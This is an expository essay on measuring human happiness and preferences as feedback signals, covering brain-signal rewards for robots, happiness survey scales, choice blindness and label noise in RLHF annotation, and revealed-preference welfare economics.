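Researchers have begun to use brain signals as feedback for machines. Their experiments mostly measure the error-related potential, a brief electrical response in the brain when a person notices a mistake. This is easier to measure than happiness, so the experiments largely avoid the calibration problem. People produce the response without trying, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it through electroencephalography (EEG).

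Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a public collection of EEG recordings from 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. They tested a decoder on each person after training it on the other eleven. Accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, but only slightly better than chance for some people. The mood-predicting wristband needs this kind of test. The results suggest that brain reactions to errors are fairly similar in different people.

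The decoder estimates p, the probability that the person has just noticed an error, and the robot receives 1 − p as part of its reward. The robot was a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting other objects. One version was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions. It never succeeded in the last third of training. A version that also received the brain-based reward succeeded 39 percent of the time, and one with detailed guidance written by engineers succeeded 54 percent. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based version comparable to the engineered one, which is generous given the gap of 15 percentage points.

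In a follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints for longer and varied the influence of the brain signals. They used the reward

r = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the ordinary reward for success and collisions, and α is the weight on the signal. If the decoder is 80 percent sure that the person noticed an error, and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.09. If the decoder has no idea, so that p = 0.5, the signal makes no difference. The arm succeeded 22 percent of the time without the signal and 37 percent of the time with α = 0.3. With α = 0.5 it succeeded only 14 percent of the time, which is worse than having no signal, though it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that too much weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm overcautious. In the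 earlier experiment, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, had worked best. Success also varied widely within each condition, so it would be unwise to read much into any particular weight.

A bigger weakness is that nobody was watching either simulated arm. Both experiments replayed the old recordings, and neither paper explains how the researchers matched recordings to movements. If they used a rule to detect the arm's mistakes and played an error response after each one, the rule supplied the useful information and the recordings added realistic noise. If they played the recordings in order, the reward would have been unrelated to the arm's movements, and it would be hard to explain why it helped. Either way, the experiments don't show that a person sitting beside a robot could train it with her reactions.

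Blood flow offers another way to get feedback from the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Tufts University team that ran the headband study mentioned at the start. It also involved 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the program played well at first, but in roughly 30 percent of cases it began to play badly. The researchers judged its moves by comparing them with those of ten near-optimal programs, then trained classifiers to predict these judgements from near-infrared measurements of blood flow at the front of the brain, which lag several seconds behind events.

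Santaniello and colleagues' neural network scored about 77 percent at telling good play from bad, and 72 percent at distinguishing good, poor and terrible play. Both scores are higher than the averages in the earlier paper. Choices in the analysis seem to matter a lot, since keeping only three simple features of the signal raised one score from 72 to 86 percent. Most of the classifiers did poorly on people and on tasks that were not in their training data. The researchers did not train any agent on the signals, so the effect on learning is unknown.

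As in the headband study, the labels in these experiments describe the machine's performance, which the researchers could check without knowing how anyone felt. The accuracy figures are therefore easier to trust than figures for happiness would be, but they don't measure happiness. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to take her job may be unhappy as she watches it put down the can perfectly, yet show no error response.

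## What people say about their own feelings and preferences

The simplest way to find out whether the warehouse worker is unhappy is to ask her, but different questions measure different things. "How do you feel right now?" is about a moment, while "How satisfied are you with your life?" may make her think about her children and her mortgage as well as the robot.

### Asking about moments, days and whole lives

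In experience sampling, researchers prompt people by phone at random times to report how they feel and what they are doing. This measures felt happiness at least as closely as any other kind of self-report, because people hardly have to remember anything. But they tend not to respond when they are driving, arguing or asleep, so the moments missing from the data aren't typical.

Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues introduced a less burdensome method, day reconstruction, in 2004. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as the commute or lunch, and rate how they felt during each. Researchers then weight each rating by how long the episode lasted. Someone who rates an hour's commute at 2 and three hours with friends at 6 averages (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5. This method also measures felt happiness, but it relies on people's memory of the previous day.

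National surveys often ask a single question about how happy or satisfied people are. Bond and Lang (2018) describe several such questions in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. The Eurobarometer measures life satisfaction by asking Europeans how satisfied they are with the life they lead, with four possible answers. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether, all things considered, they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy", and leaves them to decide whether that refers to their feelings or their circumstances. In almost every year, this question has come straight after one about the respondent's marriage, which may change how much the marriage affects the answer.

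### Remembering a minute of cold water

A longer painful experience can leave a better memory, as it did for the colonoscopy patients. In 1993 Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and went on for another 30, while the experimenters warmed the water to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant. When the volunteers had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

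The usual explanation is the peak-end effect, in which people judge a past episode largely by its worst (or best) moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose, with invented ratings, that discomfort stays at 8 for the first minute and, in the longer trial, then falls steadily to 5 over the next 30 seconds. The longer trial has more total discomfort (675 rating-seconds against 480), but the average of its peak and its end is 6.5, compared with 8 for the shorter trial.

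The 22 may not have made a mistake, since someone might reasonably care about having a tolerable memory. But a hotel that asks for one rating at checkout is measuring the guests' memory of the stay, and it could raise the rating by improving the last ten minutes.

### Why averages of happiness can reverse

"Very happy" is more than "pretty happy", but the words don't specify how much more. Here are the answers from two invented towns:

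| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Southtown | 30% | 35% | 35% |

If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, Northtown averages 1.10 and Southtown 1.05. If "very happy" scores 3 instead of 2, Northtown averages 1.30 and Southtown 1.40. Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, and the survey provides no basis for choosing between them.

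Bond and Lang go further, pointing out that each answer covers a range of feelings, so the average also depends on where people are within that range. Without more assumptions, we could be sure that Northtown was happier only if nobody in Northtown answered "not too happy", nobody in Southtown answered "very happy", and the share of Northtown answering "very happy" was at least as large as the share of Southtown answering "pretty happy". None of the comparisons that Bond and Lang examined met all three conditions.

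Economists usually get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Bond and Lang reply that if x is an acceptable measure of happiness, so is exp(cx) for any positive c. It keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the top of the scale. The group's average becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a group whose members differ more gets a higher average. Suppose the bell curves give Northtown a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and Southtown a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Northtown is ahead. With c = 1, the averages are e^0.725 ≈ 2.06 for Northtown and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for Southtown, so Southtown is ahead. The order flips once c passes 0.27. For Southtown's happiness to be as lopsided as American incomes, c would have to be about 1.29, so the reversal doesn't need an outlandish scale. If the town with the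 higher mean also had the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the order instead. The ranking is safe only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, which is that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but countries don't always get happier as they get richer. In American data, the bell-curve method links higher national income with slightly lower average happiness and a smaller spread. If the bottom of the scale is stretched enough that "not too happy" includes extreme misery, a smaller spread means fewer people in that misery. At about c = 0.68, this is enough to make average happiness higher in richer years. The new relationship isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level until c reaches 2.25, so it takes less stretching to remove the paradox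 than to support a confident claim that growth makes Americans happier.

All this assumes that different groups use the answers in the same way. When a survey offers only three answers, we can't tell from the data whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. When a survey offered four or more, Bond and Lang could test whether the groups shared a standard, but only by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. They rejected a shared standard every time.

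### Replies to Bond and Lang

One reply is that most of the scales that reverse a result are too strange to worry about. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, begin by checking whether a result can reverse at all. In the example, 90 percent of Northtown and 70 percent of Southtown are at least pretty happy, but only 20 percent of Northtown is very happy, against 35 percent of Southtown. Which town comes out happier therefore depends on the scores given to each answer. If one town had led at both cut-offs, no scores that respect the order of the answers could have put it behind. To apply this check to people's feelings as well as their answers, Kaiser and Lepinteur have to assume that differences in feeling among people who give the same answer don't outweigh the differences between answers. Bond and Lang's sceptical conclusion depends on not making this assumption.

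Kaiser and Lepinteur then ran an experiment on how people use these scales and found that the steps between answers are only mildly unequal. They also reproduced 72 economics papers on wellbeing, with 3,163 results of interest. About 60 percent of the results could reverse under some scale that keeps the answers in order, but only about 20 percent could reverse under a scale as uneven as people might plausibly use. Results from natural experiments and results with high statistical significance were harder to reverse.

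The direction of a typical finding is fairly trustworthy, but its size is not. Depending on which plausible scale is used, estimates of how unemployment compares with lost income could vary by a factor of ten. A government can rely on the surveys to learn whether losing a job makes people less happy, but not to work out how much money would compensate them.

Kaiser and Lepinteur cite other economists who recommend comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. This works, but it discards a lot of information. The middle resident of each town is "pretty happy", so comparing medians doesn't show that three times as many people in Southtown are "not too happy".

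These replies leave open whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a summary of a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, suggests that it might, because of Schelling points. A Schelling point is an option that people converge on without discussing it, because each expects the others to choose it. Someone who wants a stranger to understand "7 out of 10" has a reason to use the scale in the most obvious way, and so does everyone else. The summary describes the evidence as "thin-ish".

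Better evidence comes from what people do after they answer. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald published an analysis of surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for years. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, home or partner, the more likely they were to leave later, and the link was close to linear. This would be very surprising if people picked the numbers arbitrarily.

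The straight line is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal. It would show this only if the chance of leaving also rose linearly with real dissatisfaction, and nobody can measure that separately. Leaving a job also shows that someone wanted to get out, which isn't quite the same as having felt miserable there.

### Choice blindness among people who train AI

Developers who train chatbots mostly avoid rating scales by asking people, known as annotators, which of two answers is better. A comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is. The Bradley–Terry formula adds that information back by converting a 73 percent preference into a reward gap of 1. The method also requires annotators to have a preference to report.

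In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well annotators keep track of their own choices. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public RLHF dataset. Participants picked the answer they thought was better and, half of the time, explained why on the next page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the answer they had *rejected*, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. In the 2005 experiment that introduced choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces, and people noticed the swap at the time in 13 percent of trials.

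One of Wu's participants chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Annotators clicked before the swap, and an ordinary annotation project records the click and swaps nothing, so the result doesn't show that annotators don't know what they prefer. The explanations also suggest that many people's original choices still affected what they wrote. Of the 200 explanations, 69 referred to features of the answer the person had originally chosen, 42 referred to the swapped-in answer, and 71 were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). Some people probably noticed something odd and didn't mention it. Wu argues that this makes no difference, because an annotator who says nothing still leaves a wrong label in the data. That would be right if someone were tampering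 with the labels, but an ordinary project records the original choice.

The experiment has other limits. The explanation page showed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both on the screen. Language models judged whether each explanation showed that the participant had noticed the swap. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels for only 56.1 percent of the pairs, when chance would give 50, which is more worrying for developers. They may have had different tastes from the original annotators, or may have been skimming.

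### How much mislabelling a reward model can absorb

Wu also reversed some of the labels in the same dataset at random, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their labels intact. The standard measure is accuracy, or how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the training labels were reversed, by 2.5 points at 20 percent and by 4.5 points at 30 percent. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers had already halved when 16 percent of the labels were reversed for this model, and 33 percent for the larger one.

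The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A, and a share s of labels are reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.3, p′ is 0.62. A still has the majority, as it would for any s below one half, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would rank the pair correctly. But the reward gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49 when p′ replaces p.

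Real models learn from limited data, so some of their rankings change as well. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model. Some of those changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so accuracy barely changed.

To test whether this matters in practice, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best. When an uncorrupted model judged the selected answers, the benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the corrupted model's scores for its own selections rose as the number of candidates grew.

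Random reversal may understate the problem, since people are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model's rankings changed on 40 percent of test pairs, about twice as many as with random reversals at the same rate. But both models were small by commercial standards, and the larger one was more robust. Wu also estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the dataset was already wrong.

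Together, the swapping and training experiments show that a developer who watched only accuracy could miss many bad labels. They don't establish that the labels are bad, and the 91 percent in the swapping experiment doesn't correspond to any particular rate of corruption in the training experiment.

### Whether annotations are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators had no preference behind many of their labels, which is a worse problem than recording a preference wrongly. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness.

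In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people rated replies out of 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where there was nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. For example, someone rating a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might find it balanced one day and evasive the next. These classifications are the researchers' judgements. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

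Their other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for the wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. However, the average ratings for that pair also differed by 15 points, so the raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

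The most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of the requests. The method works like this:

1. Language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children.
2. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divide the variance of the ratings within the theme by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.
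3. They repeatedly draw five annotators for each request and take a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful.
4. They compare the verdicts of all annotators with those of the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

The appendix reports that 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) flipped when only the consistent half voted. Another 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half voted. Together that makes 28, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure seems to combine both comparisons and overstate the effect of filtering.

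A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't test whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on the same subject that ranged from innocent to appalling, so a careful annotator *should* give very different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates every request about children at 95 would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a parent's question from a predator's. This could also help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily no matter who votes.

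Li and colleagues attribute disagreement in the same data partly to differences in values, and found that safety models predicted ratings better when they adapted to individual annotators. Adapting would help little if the ratings were mostly noise. But some of the improvement may come from learning that one annotator uses high numbers and another low ones, which is Bond and Lang's problem of different standards.

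Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to abandon RLHF. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting models. They suggest asking some annotators the same question twice, which is cheap and would give developers a much better idea of how many labels to trust.

### Behaviour that people mean as information

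A self-report is behaviour too, but the speaker usually intends it to tell someone what she feels or wants. She can therefore be specific, and the listener can ask what she meant. The warehouse worker can say that she is pleased with the robot and frightened for her job, which her pulse and facial expression would not convey. Because she is choosing what to communicate, she can also lie or say what her manager would like to hear. A thumbs-up in a chat window is less informative than it looks, partly because the user may not be trying to tell anyone how they feel.

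Researchers also use self-reports to check most of the other measures, such as smiles and brain decoders. The case against self-reports also relies heavily on them. Kahneman's volunteers reported their discomfort both during and after the cold-water trials, and without the running reports nobody would have known that the trial they preferred to repeat had hurt more.

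## Choices as evidence of happiness

Economists have long trusted what people choose more than what they say, partly because people can lose money by buying carelessly but lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had oranges for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she shouldn't buy the oranges next week if she can still afford the apples. It leaves out her feelings, which aren't needed to predict what she will buy.

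When economists judge policies, they usually infer that a shopper who chooses apples over oranges is better off with apples, and that a law taking apples off the shelves would make her worse off.

### Two assumptions behind the added step

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, set out exactly what this step assumes. Let X be the menu of options in front of a person, and let h(x|X) be how happy she is if she picks x from X. If c(X) is the option she actually picks, her happiness when she faces menu X is

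H(X) = h(c(X)|X)

Policymakers need to know H, because laws and taxes mostly change what people can choose from. To infer H from choices, economists assume two things:

1. Rationality: c(X) is the option in X with the highest h(x|X).
2. Menu independence: h(x|X) = h(x|Y) whenever x is on both menus. An apple makes the shopper equally happy whether or not there was candy beside it.

Suppose she picks candy from {candy, apple}. By the first assumption, h(candy|{candy, apple}) is greater than h(apple|{candy, apple}). By the second, h(apple|{candy, apple}) equals h(apple|{apple}), her happiness when only apples are available. So taking the candy away would make her less happy. This conclusion doesn't follow without the second assumption, because her choice shows only that candy makes her happier than an apple would while candy is available, and a ban would make candy unavailable.

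The example of the man with amnesia and two toasters casts doubt on the first assumption, because his decision utility and experienced utility differ. Kőszegi and Rabin show that even if that assumption holds fully, choices don't reveal H.

### Candy, cake and an early death

Here are two invented people who always choose what makes them happiest:

| | Dana's happiness | Eli's happiness |
|---|---|---|
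| Eats candy, with both on offer | 6 | 6 |
| Eats an apple, with both on offer | 4 | 4 |
| Eats an apple, with nothing else on offer | 4 | 8 |

Dana likes candy more than apples. Eli would enjoy an apple most, but only if there is no candy around to tempt him. Given both, each of them eats the candy, so a shopkeeper can't tell them apart by their choices. If the shop stops selling candy, Dana's happiness falls from 6 to 4, while Eli's rises from 6 to 8.

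Kőszegi and Rabin also give a deliberately absurd case. Imagine a woman for whom

h(death|{death}) > h(cake|{cake, death}) > h(death|{cake, death})

A hypothetical woman is happiest when a painful early death is her only option, but she takes cake instead whenever she can. Her choices are the same as everyone else's, so we can't tell from them that she would have been happier with no alternative to death. Nobody thinks such a woman exists, but we have to use common sense to rule her out.

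The general result is that for any record of choices, and any menu Z in it, there is a way of assigning happiness that makes every choice rational and makes Z the menu on which the person is happiest. The proof takes three steps:

1. On every menu, give the chosen option a happiness of 1 and all the others 0. Every choice is now rational, and H is 1 for every menu.
2. Add 1 to every option on menu Z. The person still chooses the same thing from Z, because all its options have gone up together.
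3. H(Z) is now 2, and H is still 1 everywhere else.

Z could be any menu, including {death}. Collecting more choices only adds menus to the record, and the same three steps still work. Kőszegi and Rabin call the theorem trivial once stated. Daswani and Leike similarly added a constant to all of an agent's rewards, but here each menu can have its own constant.

### Letting people choose their menu

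The natural reply is to let people choose between menus. If Eli walks an extra mile to a greengrocer that sells no candy, he shows that he is better off without it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on choices like this. The theory works for people who are willing to remove the temptation themselves.

But suppose Eli would feel like a weakling if he ever avoided candy on purpose. He then goes to the ordinary shop every time and buys candy there, just as Dana does, although he would still be happier if the shop ran out. Kőszegi and Rabin show that the same problem arises for anyone whose happiness depends only on what they could have got and what they ended up with. When such a person chooses between the menus {apple} and {candy, apple}, they could have candy whichever menu they pick, so they are choosing from {candy, apple}. Their choices can't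 show how they would feel with candy out of reach, because that only happens if someone takes it away without asking them.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, adapt another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. An earlier draft by Bernheim and colleagues contains a formula for people like her:

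U(X, x) = u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)]

Here u(x) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The bracket is the difference in virtue between the most virtuous option y on the menu and the one she chose, and it is subtracted from u(x) as a penalty. Suppose she can keep $10, which is worth 10 to her and has a virtue score of 0, or split it evenly, which is worth 5 and has a virtue score of 8. Splitting it gives her 5 with no penalty, while keeping it gives her 10 − 8 = 2, so she splits it. If someone handed her the $10 with no option to split it, there would be no penalty and she would get the full 10.

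If we let Norma delegate the decision to a stranger who will certainly give her everything, she can still halve the money. Delegating is therefore worth 2, and she turns it down. Someone who had watched her for years would conclude that she is glad to have the chance to share.

One could avoid the problem by assuming that only the last step of a decision stirs feelings, so that choosing a menu is emotionally neutral even if choosing from it isn't. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this, since if picking a dish can make someone anxious, so can picking the restaurant. They also prove that the assumption can't be tested with the choices it is meant to interpret. In their model, each step of a decision can itself make the person feel better or worse, and a record of choices with any fixed number of steps is compatible with every possible u.

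More realistic cases than Norma's are easy to find. Rabin and another economist showed in 2002 that most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have both receive $10, which seems to show that people hardly mind getting less than someone else. But Kőszegi and Rabin point out that people might be happier if someone imposed the $10 each and still not choose it themselves, because they would feel even worse about costing a stranger $15 out of envy. They leave the question open and say that surveys of how satisfied people would be might give the better answer, although the 2002 paper implied the opposite. Curiosity raises the same problem, since a patient might be happiest if nobody could find out when she will die, yet ask for the test result as soon as there is one.

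The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF has the same gap, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to that question changes no predicted choice. This doesn't matter if a chatbot only has to find the best answer. But a video service that decides which ten films to put on someone's screen is choosing between menus, and clicks within each menu don't show which menu leaves the viewer happier. A company that fills this gap by measuring time spent on its platform is assuming that more time means more value.

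### What modest extra assumptions can add

Kőszegi and Rabin still want economists to learn from choices. They describe many of their examples as boundary cases and think that menu independence is close enough to the truth for most purposes. A town that wants to know whether residents would like a second bakery, for example, need not worry that the extra option itself will make them unhappy. But they object that economists make such assumptions without noticing and then reject other evidence as unscientific. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they remark that a theorist who makes assumptions about well-being goes beyond observed choices just as much as a psychologist who observes people's smiles.

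With a sensible assumption, choices can even reveal a preference that the person failed to act on. Suppose a woman bets on the next flip of a fair coin. Before seeing any flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails to one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. After three heads in a row, she switches to the second bet, although it pays less on average. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

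Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to one that gives 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. When she hasn't seen any flips, she takes the bets with more fruit. An observer who assumed she was rational would have to say that a run of heads makes her want less fruit. Someone who knows that she mistakenly thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads can infer that she likes oranges better, because she gave up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails.

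The observer has still assumed something that her choices don't show. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that all her bets could be explained without any mistake if she enjoys betting on tails after heads. They prefer to explain them by the gambler's fallacy because that also predicts what she will do in new cases. This explanation requires some idea of which mistakes people tend to make, and a learner with no information about how a person is irrational is in a much worse position.

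Happiness data can fill the gap more directly, if researchers compare the right groups. Comparing smokers with non-smokers is a poor way to judge a smoking ban, because people who choose differently from the same menu probably differ in other ways. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing everyone who is free to smoke with everyone who isn't:

p × h(smoke|{smoke, don't}) + (1 − p) × h(don't|{smoke, don't}) versus h(don't|{don't})

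where p is the share who smoke when they can. They cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan that came close to this. It found that people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. This is evidence about menus that no record of cigarette purchases could supply, although it inherits the problems of happiness surveys.

### Would people choose what they think would make them happier?

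Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem assumes, only for the sake of argument, that people choose what makes them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested something close to that assumption. They described pairs of options and asked people which one they would choose and which one would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One of the 13 scenarios offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with six.

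The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 Americans, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most answered both questions, but some answered only one so that the researchers could check whether the first answer influenced the second. On average, people chose the option they expected to be better for their well-being 83 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent across combinations of scenario, sample and wording.

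| Scenario | Respondents | Same option for both questions | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | No clear pattern |
| Sleep or income | Telephone sample | 92% | 7% expected to be happier with sleep but chose income |
| Sleep or income | Waiting room | 87% | 12% expected to be happier with sleep but chose income |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75% | 23% expected to be happier with sleep but chose income |
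| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% expected to be happier following the interest but chose the career |

The students' figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. Benjamin and colleagues included the choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, since it is hard to think of a reason to pick a fruit other than enjoying it. The high agreement on that choice suggests that the mismatches in other scenarios aren't just careless answers. The mismatches also mostly run in one direction. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being.

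Some surveys also asked how the options would affect other parts of life. People were more likely to choose an option if they expected it to give them a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their life, a happier family or higher social status, even when expected well-being was the same. None of these factors predicted choices nearly as well as people's own expected well-being did. Expected life satisfaction matched choices better than expected happiness did, with mismatches in only 11 percent of cases in the waiting room.

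All the choices were hypothetical, and people may misjudge both what they would do and how they would feel. A student may say she would take the practical career because it sounds responsible. But wrong expectations about happiness can't explain the mismatches, because the study compares people's choices with those same expectations. If a student expects to be less happy as an accountant and chooses accountancy anyway, her answers don't show whether she wants something besides happiness, as Ines did on her mountain, or is failing to act on what she wants.

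The study also does not test menu independence, since both questions concern the same two options. Participants did not have to say how they would feel about the $80,000 job if the other job had never existed.

### An experiment on dividing a few dollars

Bernheim and colleagues wanted to measure how much the act of choosing matters. In 2021 they recruited 2,800 people online and analysed responses from 2,740. In one task, participants chose how to divide money with a stranger. For example, they might choose either $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the stranger. In another task, a computer imposed one of these divisions, and participants were shown no alternative. After each decision, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction an outcome gave or would give them. They rated both the options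 they had taken and those they had turned down.

The method for turning these ratings into a measure of welfare has three steps.

1. Find out how much each feeling matters to people by seeing which options they choose. Each option gets a score v, equal to w₁ × guilt + w₂ × pride and so on, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(v). This is the Boltzmann rule with feelings in place of a reward. The researchers pick the weights w that best fit the choices.
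2. Apply those weights to the feelings people report when the computer decides. This gives a score for an outcome nobody chose.
3. Convert scores into dollars by checking how much the score rises when the computer gives a participant more money and the stranger nothing.

Suppose Norma reports guilt when she keeps the money but none when the computer gives it to her. If her choices also show that she strongly avoids guilt, the method can detect that she would rather have the money imposed on her.

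Many participants were like Norma, but to a lesser degree. Choosing $4 and leaving the stranger nothing when they could have split the money equally was worth only $2.31 to the average participant, on a scale where receiving the same $4 from the computer is worth $4. Across the seven versions of the task, people valued an unequal division $1.03 more on average when the computer imposed it than when they chose it. For the more equal divisions, the difference was $0.37. Someone who relied on people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from having a fair division imposed on them. They would also overestimate the number of participants who were better off with the fairer division, by between 7 and just over 15 percent depending on the version.

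Part of this difference comes from ignorance rather than freedom from responsibility, because participants weren't told what else they might have got when the computer decided. In a variant where they were told, the extra value of having the computer decide fell to $0.17 for the fairer divisions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but was still $0.76 for the less fair ones. So the evidence that choosing itself makes people worse off is much stronger for selfish outcomes.

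Other studies have tried to measure the burden of a decision by offering people money to avoid it. Bernheim and colleagues tested this method by letting some participants take a payment and leave, without the stranger ever knowing that there had been anything to share. When the choice was between $2 each and $4 for oneself, people would leave for $4.11 but not for less, which would usually be taken to mean that the chance to divide the money was worth $4.11 to them. The new method valued being made to take part in the same task at $5.01. The payment method gave too low a value in two of the three versions tested, partly because having an exit made people feel worse about staying. People also felt worse about taking the exit than about getting the same money from the computer, so letting them choose which options they faced didn't remove the feelings that come with choosing.

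### Why a happiness rating doesn't replace the choices

Bernheim and colleagues object to asking people how happy they are with each outcome instead of looking at their choices. Someone who gives a single rating has to decide how to combine different feelings, and the wording of the question influences how they do it. Suppose Norman's comfort is 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher is better. If he takes "happiness" to be mainly about food, he may give hunger twice the weight and answer 4. If he takes "satisfaction" to be mainly about energy, he may give tiredness twice the weight and answer 5. We can't tell from either word which weighting reflects what matters to Norman.

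In the experiment, happiness and satisfaction were the two strongest predictors of choice. Moving an option's happiness rating from the bottom of the scale to the top made people 31 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the same change in its satisfaction rating made them 39 points more likely. With both held fixed, financial satisfaction still added 28 points, while guilt took away 13 and unfairness 10. Correcting for careless ratings hardly changed these figures. The overall ratings seem to have reflected the pleasant feelings more fully than the unpleasant ones, so they understated the value of sharing. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that expected well-being predicts choices well but leaves some of them unexplained.

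The result is a problem for happiness ratings only if choices are the right guide to how much each feeling should count. Bernheim and colleagues think they are, because in their view people are well off when they get what they want. Someone who thinks only felt happiness matters could reply that people give guilt more weight than its unpleasantness deserves. Because the method takes its weights from what people choose, it would also reproduce any mismatch between how much people want something and how much they like it.

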